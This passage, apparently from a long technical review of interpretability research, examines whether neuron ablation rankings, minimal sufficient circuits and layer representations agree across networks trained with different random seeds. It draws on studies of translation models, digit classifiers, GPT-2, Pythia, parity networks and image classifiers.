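|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 232, 208, 47 | 0.59, 0.72, 0.57 | 14, 8, 11 |
| French | 499, 361, 253 | 0.60, 0.61, 0.37 | 37, 28, 140 |
| Arabic | 383, 166, 331 | 0.38, 0.63, 0.59 | 119, 4, 17 |
| Russian | 259, 23, 214 | 0.64, 0.71, 0.65 | 10, 10, 25 |
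| Chinese | 49, 159, 467 | 0.58, 0.76, 0.54 | 5, 5, 5 |

The neuron numbers are unrelated, as permutation symmetry predicts, but the ranks are fairly similar. The detector is in the top 50 in 13 of the 15 networks, but in the top ten in only seven. Someone who examined the second Spanish run and reported a parentheses neuron "among the ten most important" would be wrong about most of the other runs. Reporting it as "among the top 10%" would be correct for nearly all of them.

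In the two exceptions, the third French run and the first Arabic run, the best detector has an F1 below 0.4, and the second-best neuron is almost as good (0.35 and 0.36). In the other 13 networks, the best detector scores at least 0.54 and is usually far ahead of the second. These two networks apparently have no dedicated parentheses neuron, though they may still handle parentheses well by combining several weak detectors. The ranks of their best detectors, 140 and 119, therefore don't show a neuron keeping its role and losing its importance.

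Even among the clear detectors, quality doesn't determine rank. The third Chinese run has a weaker detector than either of the first two French runs, but it ranks 5th while theirs rank 37th and 28th. Rank also depends on the score used. The second Arabic run's detector ranks 4th by MaxCorr, 117th by MinCorr and 67th by the weighted-sum score. Only seven of the 15 detectors rank in the top 50 by MinCorr. One reason may be that MinCorr depends on the worst match, so a single network without a clean detector lowers the scores of the detectors in every network compared with it.

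These ranks probably overstate how well independent measurements would agree, because each network's scores depend on the other networks. If two parentheses neurons are each other's best match, with a correlation of 0.8, both receive a MaxCorr score of 0.8, so part of the agreement in rank is automatic. Ranking each network's neurons by their own ablation losses would avoid this problem, but Bau and colleagues do not report the effect of erasing each parentheses neuron alone.

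A neuron's closest match can be much weaker in one run of a task than in another. Bau and colleagues started with a neuron that tracks verb tense in an English–Arabic translation network and found its closest match in each of 14 other translation networks. The correlations, ignoring sign, were 0.69, 0.58 and 0.48 in the three French runs, but 0.51, 0.30 and 0.18 in the three Chinese ones. In all 15 networks, the original neuron or its match was among the five best tense detectors, and in nine it was the best. Tense detection therefore recurs more reliably than a correlation threshold of 0.5 would suggest, since eight of the 14 matches have a correlation of 0.5 or less.

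The training data could account for some of the variation in both examples. A network whose training data happened to contain few parentheses might be less likely to form a dedicated detector for them. Retraining on identical data could therefore give closer agreement, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the random starting weights.

### Whether one network gives the same ranking

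Ranking neurons by how strongly they correlate with neurons in other networks requires several trained networks. Dalvi and colleagues tested whether one network would be enough by ranking its neurons by activation variance and by distance from the mean. Fewer than 10% of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the top 50 of the cross-network ranking.

Fewer than 10% of 50 neurons is at most four. With about 2,000 neurons in total, two unrelated rankings would share 1.25 of their top 50 on average, and four or more only 3–4% of the time. The rankings could therefore be unrelated or weakly related.

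Both lists rank the neurons of the same network, one by activation variance and the other by recurrence. Their low overlap shows that activation variance is a poor substitute for recurrence. Because both rankings come from one training run, the comparison doesn't show how either would change with a different seed.

Dalvi and colleagues' comparison also does not discredit ablation rankings from a single network, because it did not include one. Their check suggests that ablation might have done better. Removing neurons in order of variance or distance from the mean did less damage than removing them in order of recurrence, whether removal started from the high end or the low end. An ablation ranking is based directly on that damage, although it may not find the most harmful set of 50.

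Probing, a very different method that uses only one network, also found some of the top neurons. When Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe to predict a word's position in the sentence, the neurons it relied on most were position neurons that also ranked high by recurrence. A single network can apparently be enough to find neurons that other runs also contain when one or two neurons clearly represent a property. But for parts of speech and word meaning, removing neurons in the probe's order did less damage than removing them in order of recurrence.

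### Twenty small digit classifiers

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to testing ablation rankings across seeds, because the researchers removed every first-layer neuron, one at a time, in 20 networks with different initial weights. The networks are very small, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, and classify images of handwritten digits.

A separate network of the same kind, which was first examined in detail, classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mainly because the network could no longer recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing neuron 3 lowered it by 25.4 points, neuron 20 by 14.6, and neuron 19 by 11.6, with most of that last loss on the digit 1. Removing neuron 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, and three other neurons had similarly small effects. Removing neuron 3 also raised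 accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so a neuron that is important overall can reduce accuracy on one class.

This network followed the earlier rule that neurons matter more when their incoming weights change more in training. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test to compare each neuron's 784 incoming weights before and after training. The test's p-value is close to 0 when two sets of numbers clearly differ. The weights of the four least important neurons did not change significantly.

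They then repeated the analysis in the 20 other networks. Within individual networks, all the correlations except two Pearson coefficients supported the same relation. Checking each network separately was necessary because differences between networks could have produced a correlation over all 400 neurons together. The rule therefore holds across seeds, at least for this tiny architecture.

The rule's accuracy probably depends on how one measures the change. The Mann–Whitney test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be larger than the other. If training made a neuron's weights much more extreme, with equal numbers of increases and decreases, the test could miss it.

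Class selectivity was less consistent. For each class, the researchers calculated how much the loss of accuracy varied depending on which neuron they removed. A large variation means that recognition of that digit depends heavily on a few neurons. On average over the 20 networks, the digits 1 and 4 had the most concentrated representations, and 2 had one of the least concentrated. Individual networks often departed from this average, and the researchers concluded that the selectivity of the classes is "rather unique to each network". A finding that one network relies on a few neurons to recognise 4s might therefore not hold in another training run.

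Each of these 20 networks has an ablation score for every neuron in the layer, so the study could have tested directly whether the same neurons matter most in each network by matching the neurons and comparing their ranks. It did not make that comparison, and its results cover only the rule that predicts importance and how each class is spread over the neurons.

### How redundancy makes ranks unstable

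The same study may help explain why ranks might disagree. In the network the researchers examined in detail, removing some pairs of neurons did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone. For example, the network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly when either neuron 12 or neuron 19 was removed alone, but misclassified them when both were removed.

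The researchers interpret this as redundancy: if two neurons represent the same feature, either can make up for the other's removal. But the result could also arise because accuracy changes only when the correct class loses its lead. Suppose the correct class leads by three points, and two neurons each contribute two points to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves the correct class one point ahead, but removing both puts it one point behind, so the answer is wrong. This could happen even if the two neurons respond to entirely different parts of the image. Measuring loss as well as accuracy would help distinguish the explanations, because loss changes as the lead shrinks, even while the answer stays correct.

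Under either explanation, removing one neuron at a time understates what the pair does together. Redundancy also gives the seed a direct way to change the ranking. Recall that a hidden layer's output is the sum of vⱼaⱼ over its neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 have the same incoming weights, they have the same activation a, and together they contribute

v₁a + v₂a = (v₁ + v₂)a

Only the sum v₁ + v₂ affects the output. Two networks could compute the same function even if one had the whole sum on neuron 1 and the other had it split equally between the two neurons. Every split gives the same accuracy, so the random starting weights can determine which one training produces.

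A penalty on large weights doesn't necessarily determine how neurons divide a role either. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights of length p and outgoing weights of length q, only the product pq affects the size of its contribution. For a given product, the usual penalty, p² + q², is smallest when p and q are equal, and its value is then 2pq. If two such neurons share the role, their smallest possible penalties add up to the same total as for one neuron filling it alone, however the role is divided between them.

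Ablation scores differ across training runs. Suppose that removing a whole role from a network raises the loss by 10, and that removing part of it raises the loss by 10 times the square of the missing share, a common approximation for a loss near its minimum. Four other neurons in the network score 7, 5, 3 and 1 in every run.

| Division of the role | Ablation scores of the pair | Ranks among six neurons | Loss increase if both are missing |
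|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 10 and 0 | 1st and 6th | 10 |
| 80% and 20% | 6.4 and 0.4 | 2nd and 6th | 10 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | tied for 4th | 10 |

The most important neuron in the first network has two equally good counterparts in the third, and neither ranks in the top three. Matching doesn't solve this problem, because all these neurons have identical activations up to scale, so every correlation between them is 1. In this extreme case, the same role appears in every run, but the ranking changes completely.

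Removing similar neurons together gives the same answer, 10, for every division, but the groups are hard to choose. A layer of 20 neurons has 190 pairs, while GPT-2 medium has about 4.8 billion, and many roles may involve more than two neurons. A practical shortcut is to group neurons within the network whose activations are highly correlated and remove each group together. The 105 universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found responding to the start-of-text marker would be an obvious case to try. This shortcut would miss neurons that compensate for each other but respond to different inputs.

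Other neurons can also take over a role after training. A second experiment in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* used VGG-19, a much larger image classifier. The researchers removed a quarter of the filters in one of its two most important layers, then trained the damaged network further. After one pass through the training data, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) was within one percentage point of the original. Repeated rounds of damage and training eventually removed about 80% of a layer's filters, and accuracy still returned to within four points. An important layer's filters are thus largely replaceable, which makes it less surprising if another training run reaches the same accuracy with different ones.

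Chen and colleagues found a limit to this recovery when they removed the largest 10% of a classifier's weights and retrained the rest. Accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level, and nearly all of the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%. The two experiments removed different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a small part of a network may be hard to replace while most of the rest is interchangeable. Neither experiment shows whether that part would be the same after training from scratch.

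### Removing the universal neurons from GPT-2

Nandan and colleagues tested the importance of universal neurons in a language model. In each trial, they set the outputs of chosen feed-forward neurons to zero and recorded the increase in loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities for the next token changed.

In the first version of their paper, Nandan and colleagues report that removing all universal neurons (those with an excess correlation above 0.5) changed the predictions substantially, while removing all non-universal neurons changed them minimally. The results were similar at all three stages of training and with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. They conclude that universal neurons are core components of what the model has learned.

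The comparison group needs a closer look. At the last stage of training, about 2,100 of GPT-2 small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons were universal. If the researchers removed all the others, they deleted 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons without retraining and hardly affected its predictions, which would be an extraordinary result for pruning.

A more ordinary possibility is that they removed a sample of non-universal neurons, perhaps as many as there were universal ones. They call the non-universal neurons a "control" when describing their method, which would fit a sample. But the first version of the paper doesn't give the number removed or describe choosing a sample, so the size of the control group is unclear.

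The two readings support very different conclusions. On the literal reading, nearly all important neurons must be universal, because removing all the others together does little. Redundancy aside, the top of a single-neuron ranking would then have a good chance of recurring in other training runs. At the stricter threshold of 0.6, the non-universal group also includes about 1,200 neurons that count as universal at 0.5. If removing this larger group still did little, most of the damage from removing the universal group at 0.5 must have come from the 2.4% of neurons with the closest counterparts.

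If the groups were equal in size, the experiment would show only that universal neurons are more important on average. Non-universal neurons outnumber them by more than 16 to one. If universal neurons were five times as important on average, they would account for only about 23% of the network's total importance, ignoring interactions between neurons. Many of the highest-ranked neurons could then have no close counterpart in another run.

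Layer also complicates the comparison. Removing the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than removing those of any deeper layer. A random sample from the whole network might contain fewer first-layer neurons than the universal group does, in which case depth would explain some of the difference. Nandan and colleagues partly address this by testing each layer separately. They report that universal neurons had larger effects within layers too, but again don't say how many neurons they removed from each group.

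It is also unclear how many networks the test covered. Nandan and colleagues say they identified universal neurons by comparing network *a* with the four others, which gives four sets of neurons in one network. But they also describe the layer-by-layer results as averages over five models. Removing four overlapping sets of neurons from one network would be much weaker evidence than separate tests in five networks.

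A fair control would use many random sets of non-universal neurons, each with the same number of neurons per layer as the universal set. Matching the sets by weight size would also help, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights. If removing the universal neurons still did more damage than removing nearly all of these sets, one could attribute the difference to something other than the neurons' number, depth or weight size.

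### Comparing ablation ranks directly

The direct way to test whether the same neurons matter most in each run is to rank each run's neurons by ablation loss, match neurons across runs by their activations, and compare the ranks. None of the studies in this section reports a rank correlation of this kind, so they leave open how many of a network's top 50 neurons would have matches in the top 50 after retraining with a new seed.

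The measurement would take little compute for GPT-2 small, and the five runs are public. Removing each of the 36,864 neurons separately in all five runs takes 184,320 ablations, and testing each ablation on 100,000 tokens means processing about 18 billion tokens. A forward pass needs roughly 250 million operations per token, so a single processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 13 hours. Reliably ranking neurons with very small effects would take more than 100,000 tokens per neuron, but the question mostly concerns the top neurons, which would need fewer.

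The result would be easier to interpret if the researchers also removed groups of similar neurons. If importance rankings differed across runs for single neurons but not for matched groups, redundancy would be a likely cause. If the rankings differed for groups too, the runs would probably depend on different features, or on the same features to different degrees.

None of these experiments covers fine-tuning a shared checkpoint with several seeds either. In that setting, researchers can compare rankings by neuron index, at least after short fine-tuning. The rankings should agree closely, but that could be because fine-tuning selects the same neurons in every run or because it leaves the checkpoint's original ranking mostly intact.

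To separate these possibilities, one can compare how each neuron's score has changed since the checkpoint. If s₀ is a neuron's score in the checkpoint, and s₁ and s₂ are its scores in two fine-tuned runs, the changes are

s₁ − s₀ and s₂ − s₀

The two changes can be correlated even if fine-tuning has no effect on any neuron's true importance, because both contain the same measurement error in s₀. If the errors in the three scores are independent and equally large, the correlation in that case will be 0.5. Scoring the checkpoint twice on separate inputs, and using one set of scores for each run, removes this false agreement.

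## Whether the smallest sufficient set of components is the same across seeds

A neuron ranking scores components one at a time, whereas in a circuit study researchers look for a set of components that is enough to produce a behaviour. A sufficient set could change less than a ranking when the network is retrained. If two neurons share a role, their ranks can change with how they divide it, but together they perform the whole role in every run. The smallest sufficient set can still change size, because a network that puts the entire role on one neuron needs only that neuron.

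Few researchers have compared circuits across seeds. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small usually doesn't know whether training with another seed would have produced it.

### How an interchange intervention works

To test whether a set S of components carries a piece of information, researchers can transplant the components' activations from one input to another:

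1. Run the network on a base input.
2. Run it on a donor input that calls for a different answer, and record the activations.
3. Run the base input again, but give the components in S the values they had in the donor run. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Check whether the output now matches the donor's answer.

The share of input pairs on which the output follows the donor is the success rate of the set, μ(S). The circuit size at a threshold τ is the number of components in the smallest set that beats the threshold:

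M(τ) = the smallest |S| for which μ(S) > τ

Unlike zeroing a neuron, this procedure inserts values that the network produces, although the mixture of base and donor values may never occur naturally. It also tests something narrower than importance. Swapping a component that does the same work on both inputs changes nothing, so the component can be essential to the task and still be left out of the smallest set.

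### Thirty parity networks

*Same behavior, different mechanism* studies 30 small recurrent networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Each network reads six bits and tracks whether the number of ones is odd or even. The researchers gave a network two three-bit prefixes, a base and a donor, replaced the base values of some of its six hidden neurons with the donor's, and then let it read a three-bit suffix. For example, with base 110, donor 100 and suffix 010, the full base sequence has three ones and the full donor sequence has two, so the intervention succeeds if the network answers "even".

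There are only 64 possible sets of neurons and 512 combinations of prefixes and suffix, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly. At a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set has two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. All 30 networks have perfect accuracy, so neither the recipe nor the accuracy determines how many neurons hold the running parity.

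The 0.9 threshold is more lenient than it looks, because the base and donor prefixes have the same parity in half of the combinations, and the network gets those right without any swap. A set can therefore exceed 0.9 overall while succeeding on little more than 80% of the combinations where the parities differ.

Two networks can also compute parity the same way even if the smallest sufficient set has two neurons in one and three in the other. One network might store the running parity mostly in two neurons, while the other spreads it over three. Swapping only two of those three would move the stored value part of the way to the donor's, which may be too little to change the answer.

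### Six GPT-2 models

The same researchers applied the method to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier words to the current one. The task was indirect-object identification, the kind of sentence completion that Mahale used. Given a prompt such as "After Anna and Paul reached the museum, Paul handed a ticket to", the model should continue with "Anna", the name that is not repeated. The donor prompt repeats "Anna" instead, so the right answer is "Paul". The intervention replaces the outputs of chosen heads at the last word of the prompt with their outputs from the donor prompt. It succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

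They tested the original GPT-2 small and five models of the same size that Stanford researchers trained with the same recipe but different seeds. For each model, they selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tried all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. To check that this selection had not excluded a smaller circuit, they also tried each head alone and every pair among all 144. The table gives the highest success rate for sets of up to one, two and three heads. In the last column, 8.4 means head 4 of layer 8, counting both from zero.

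| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
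| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

All six models answer at least 98.9% of the prompts correctly. At 0.9, each of the five seed models needs two heads, and exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is sufficient in each model. At 0.95, three of the five still need two heads and the other two need three. The smallest sufficient set found for GPT-2 small at 0.95 has four heads, but the search covered only 14 selected heads, so a smaller set might exist among the rest.

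Only the comparison among the five Stanford models isolates the effect of the seed. GPT-2 small differs from them in more than its seed, because OpenAI trained it separately and the Stanford models scale their attention scores by a different amount in each layer.

Scoring heads one at a time would have described all of these models poorly. In GPT-2 small, the best single head succeeds on 7% of the prompt pairs, but the best three together succeed on 90.5%. This is partly because success requires the donor's answer to score higher than the base's, so several heads together can change the answer even if none of them can alone, as with the pairs of neurons in the digit classifier.

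The head numbers in the last column are arbitrary, like neuron numbers, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change the model. Seeds 81 and 777 both use head 8.7, but five random choices among 12 heads would produce about one such match on average.

The layers are much more informative. Every seed model's pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, as do only 288 of the 10,296 possible pairs (2.8%). This pattern was identified after seeing the results, so 2.8% isn't a proper significance level, but five independent runs would be very unlikely to all fit it by chance. The heads that carry the answer are therefore in similar layers in every run, even though how many there are can depend on the threshold.

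### Why a threshold makes the size jump

Changing the success threshold alone can change whether two seeds have the same circuit size, because circuit size is a whole number while success rates vary continuously. The best pair of heads succeeds on 90.5% of prompt pairs in seed 343 and on 97.5% in seed 81. The two models have the same circuit size at a threshold of 90%, different sizes at 95%, and the same size again at 98%, where both need three heads.

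An extreme case comes from one of the parity networks. The researchers interpolated linearly between its weights at training steps 100 and 200. Partway along, the success rate of the best three neurons rises past 0.9, and the circuit size drops from four to three. An arbitrarily small change in the weights at that point changes the reported size by one, although accuracy is 100% on both sides.

The size can also rise and fall within a single training run. For seed 21, the researchers repeated the calculation at saved checkpoints, using the 14 heads they had selected from the final model.

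| Training steps | Best pair's success rate | Circuit size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. Someone who compared seed 21 at 300,000 steps with seed 81 at the end of training might attribute the difference in circuit size to the seed, although stopping seed 21 at another point would have removed that difference. The best pair's success rate varied by 0.026 over these checkpoints, compared with 0.070 among the five finished models, so the seed probably has an effect beyond these fluctuations. That effect is a difference of a few percentage points in how completely two heads carry the answer, but describing it as "two heads against three" makes it sound like a difference in design.

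A threshold can also hide large differences. At a threshold of 0.95, neither GPT-2 small nor seed 343 has a sufficient pair of components, but the best pair succeeds on 47% of prompt pairs in one and 91% in the other. Reporting the best success rate for every set size, as in the table of six models, avoids both problems.

Sampling error can also make seeds appear to differ. The 2,048 prompt pairs are a sample of the prompts one could write, and a success rate of 0.905 on that many pairs has a standard error of about 0.0065. The best pairs of heads in seeds 49 and 343 are therefore only about one standard error above 0.9, and a fresh set of prompts could easily show that these models need three heads. At 0.95, the same two models fall short by more than six standard errors, while seeds 21 and 81 clear the threshold by at least three. The finding that all five models need two heads at 0.9 is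 therefore less secure than the disagreement among seeds at 0.95, though seed 777 could fall on either side of the higher threshold.

The closer a success rate p is to the threshold, the more prompts it takes to tell which side it is on. If Δ is the gap, the standard error falls to half the gap when the number of prompt pairs is about

n = 4p(1 − p)/Δ²

For p = 0.905 and a gap of half a percentage point, n is about 14,000. The researchers' procedure, which also has to find a sufficient set among 106 candidates, typically needed 391 interventions to establish that two heads are enough in seed 81, but 72,728 in seed 343. Studies ordinarily use far fewer. When the researchers set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's score, no set of that size was sufficient, but estimates from 100 prompts wrongly indicated that there was one in 38% of cases. With 2,000 prompts, the error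 rate was still 16%.

Exact sizes are harder to establish in larger models. One working set of three heads proves that three are enough, but proving that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. In seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers established the exact size at 0.9 in six of 16 combinations of model and task. On one task, recalling a country's capital, Qwen2.5 needs exactly two heads at 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three at 0.5 and 3 billion. Each model size is represented by a single training run, so the difference could be due to scale, the seed or anything else that varied between the models.

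### Heads that attend to the disambiguating word

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) compared how models trained from different seeds handle words with several meanings, using sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They looked for attention heads that link the ambiguous noun to the word before it, which settles its meaning. They also measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" predicts people's ratings of how related the two meanings are.

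Rivière and Trott's main model was Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads in six layers. In the standard release, one head in layer 3 puts 76% of its attention from the noun on the disambiguating word. They disabled this head and another in the same layer by zeroing the weights that determine where the heads attend. This reduced the model's fit to the human ratings more than disabling two other heads in layer 3 did. However, the intact model explains only 15% of the variance in the ratings, so these heads contribute to a task that the model does badly.

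They then examined nine more training runs of Pythia-14M with different seeds. In every run, attention to the disambiguating word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the fit to human ratings changed abruptly at about the same time. But the most attentive head was in layer 3 in roughly half the runs and in layer 4 in the others. A researcher with one run could therefore have predicted when such a head would appear in another run, but would have named the wrong layer about half the time.

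Each new Pythia seed changed the order and packing of the data as well as the initial weights, so the different layers can't be attributed to initialisation alone. Rivière and Trott, however, describe these runs as training on the same sequence of data from different initial weights.

Rivière and Trott did no ablations in the nine runs, so those runs provide evidence about where the heads attend but not about what they contribute. In the main model, when they inserted a phrase between the disambiguating word and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the most attentive head switched to the word directly before the noun, so it had apparently been attending to the previous word whatever that word was. The other head in layer 3 kept attending to "friendly". The comparison across seeds used only the original sentences, in which the disambiguating word always comes directly before the noun,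 so some of the heads it found may be general previous-word heads.

Reporting only the head with the highest attention score can, like a threshold, turn a small difference into a large one. If a run has a head in layer 3 that scores 0.71 and one in layer 4 that scores 0.70, a tiny change in either score could move the reported location by a layer. The split between layers 3 and 4 would be stronger evidence of two different arrangements if the runs in each group had no strong head in the other layer.

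### The same algorithm with different heads

The idea that a network can keep its method while changing the parts that carry it out comes largely from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They compared checkpoints and model sizes, but not runs that differed only in seed.

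They defined a circuit by reversing the usual interchange intervention. They replaced the signals along every connection outside the circuit with signals from an altered prompt, then checked whether the model still did the task. To find the circuit, they ranked connections by a gradient-based estimate of importance and kept the fewest top-ranked ones that preserved 80% of the model's performance. This method is quick, but it could miss a smaller sufficient set that doesn't follow the ranking.

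For indirect-object identification, the circuit in Pythia-160M works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that one of the names has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads pass on which name that is and where it stands.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend to the other name and copy it into the answer. Copy-suppression heads help by making the repeated name less likely.

The heads that perform these steps changed during training. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On another task, the main head for continuing a sequence (for example, from "Thursday" to "Friday") lost that function late in training, just as a head in a different layer acquired it. The model's performance did not drop in either case.

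To test whether the method itself had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type again at every checkpoint. For each step of the method, they divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling everything that could feed into the same point. The ratios stayed stable once the circuit had formed, at above 70% for the final step and generally above 50% for the others. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also had high ratios, although the larger ones used a type of head for detecting repetition that Pythia-160M lacked.

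This is good evidence that one network can carry out the same algorithm with different heads at different times. The results across sizes come closer to a test of retraining, since each size is a separate training run, but they cover only one model family and one simple task in detail. With ratios of 50% to 70%, the models may also use other routes to the answer, and these could differ between models. Circuit size fluctuated considerably during training even though the algorithm did not change. The 80% cut-off may explain some of this fluctuation, for the same reason that seed 21's size went from two to three and back.

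The components differ across seeds, but the evidence only suggests that the mechanism is the same. The sufficient pairs in the five GPT-2 models occupy similar layers, which is what we would expect if they had the same function. But *Same behavior, different mechanism* identifies the role of the heads only in GPT-2 small, where all three are S-inhibition heads. The layer-8 heads in the other models might also be S-inhibition heads, with name movers in layers 9 and 10. If so, all six models could use the same three steps and differ in how many heads share the second one. It is equally possible that some of those heads do something else.

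The tests that Tigges and colleagues used on checkpoints could settle this, because they classify heads by function and don't require matching heads by number across models. The five models are public, so a researcher could run the tests on each one and measure what fraction of the answer passes through each step. Similar fractions would show that the models share a mechanism for this task, even if different heads carry it out. If a step were missing or much weaker under some seeds, the mechanism would depend on the seed, and a circuit diagram from one run could be wrong about other runs of the same training recipe, even in broad outline.

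## Whether layers, directions and learned features agree more than neurons do

Most neurons have no close counterpart in another run, but two runs could still hold the same information and divide it differently among their neurons. If so, larger units, such as whole layers or directions that combine many neurons, should agree closely across runs.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and carries two uncorrelated quantities, p and q, with equal variance. In network A, the neurons' activations are p and q. In network B, they are (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2, which is A's activity rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron in A correlates equally with both neurons in B (0.71, ignoring sign), so neither has a clear counterpart. Yet adding and subtracting B's activations, then dividing by √2, recovers p and q exactly.

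### Comparing whole layers

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The copies received the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy.

Mehrer and colleagues compared the copies using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It measures how differently a layer responds to each pair of images and records these differences in a table. Two layers are similar if their tables agree, so the method doesn't require matching neurons between copies.

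Each table held 499,500 distances, one for each pair of the 1,000 test images. Mehrer and colleagues defined consistency as the squared correlation between two tables, the share of variance they have in common. Consistency was very high in the first layer and fell gradually to 44% in the ninth and last layer. In a second architecture, it fell to 71%. In ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the next layer.

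These figures depend on how one measures the distance between two responses. The main results use one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns, which a rotation can change. Ordinary straight-line distance doesn't have this problem, because for any rotation Q

|Qx − Qy| = |x − y|

Networks A and B in the two-neuron example would therefore have a consistency of 100% by straight-line distance. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, consistency was 74%. Rotating the same activity can't explain the remaining 26%, so these runs differ in more than how they divide activity among neurons.

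The networks differed mostly in the distances between individual images within a category, and much less in the distances between categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to each of the ten categories and compared the distances between the averages, consistency in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Training on category labels rewards a network for separating cats from trucks, for example, but doesn't directly constrain how it arranges the cats.

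Networks can show high consistency without having learned the same thing. In the last layer, consistency was high after the first pass through the training data and declined as accuracy improved. The networks all receive the same images, so they can agree early in training because their responses still mostly reflect those images. This could also explain some of the agreement in the first layer.

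A dropout rate of 60% raised consistency between runs in the last layer from 44% to 65%, apparently because images of each category clustered more tightly around an average that was already similar across networks. At 80% dropout, the consistency of these averages fell from 88% to 74%.

When neuroscientists compare the distances in a single network with those in a brain region, a good or bad fit could be partly due to the network's seed. A consistency of 44% means a correlation of 0.66 between two networks' tables, which is low enough that one network could correlate at 0.3 with a brain region and the other not at all. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like experimental participants and basing conclusions on a group of them.

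Layers agree more closely under some training setups. *Visual perception of liquids* compares 100 networks with different initial weights and data orders, using a related measure called centred kernel alignment. Layer activity was very similar across the networks, and the first layer scored just below the maximum of 1. The CIFAR-10 networks may have scored lower partly because Mehrer and colleagues square their correlations, which reduces them.

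*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) makes a looser comparison of four small language models that differed in initial weights and data order. For each token, the researchers estimated how changes to each of the 16 attention heads affect the model's prediction of that token, then plotted tokens with similar profiles close together. Tokens of the same kind, such as numbers or word endings, appeared in similar parts of all four plots. But the researchers compared the plots by eye, and in the model they studied most closely, a token's average effect over all heads accounted for most of the variation, so the plots could look alike even if individual heads did different things.

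### Shared directions

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, searches two networks for directions that carry the same signal. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons. Bau and colleagues applied the method to their translation networks in three steps:

1. In each network, keep the directions of greatest variance until they account for 99% of the total.
2. Among these, find one direction in each network so that the activations along the two correlate as strongly as possible.
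3. Find the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeat.

For the rotated networks A and B, SVCCA finds two pairs of directions with a correlation of 1. If B's activations were p and q/2, both correlations would still be 1, but the distances between inputs, which representational similarity analysis uses, would change. Because SVCCA is this flexible, it needs many inputs. With 500 neurons per network and only 500 inputs, it could find perfect correlations between two sets of noise.

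Bau and colleagues ranked the directions by these correlations and erased them from an English–Spanish network. Erasing the top five, or 1% of the 500 dimensions, lowered BLEU by 15 points. With their neuron rankings, they had to erase the top 50 neurons to lower BLEU by 15 to 20 points. Most of the top directions identified particular words, which fits their suggestion that word identity is spread over many neurons.

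The signals that these networks share are therefore important to translation, and a few directions hold much of what is spread over many neurons. But five directions aren't equivalent to five neurons, because each direction can draw on all 500 neurons and may carry far more of the layer's variance than any one of them. A useful control would be to erase the network's five directions of greatest variance, which can be found without a second network. If that did as much damage, the original result would mainly reflect the advantage of directions over neurons and would be weak evidence about recurrence.

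The result also ranks directions, not neurons, and it can't isolate the seed, because the networks differed in their training data too.

### Retraining an autoencoder on one network

A sparse autoencoder divides a layer more finely than SVCCA does. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to reconstruct the layer's activations. Researchers often treat these features as a better unit than neurons because many respond to a single recognisable thing.

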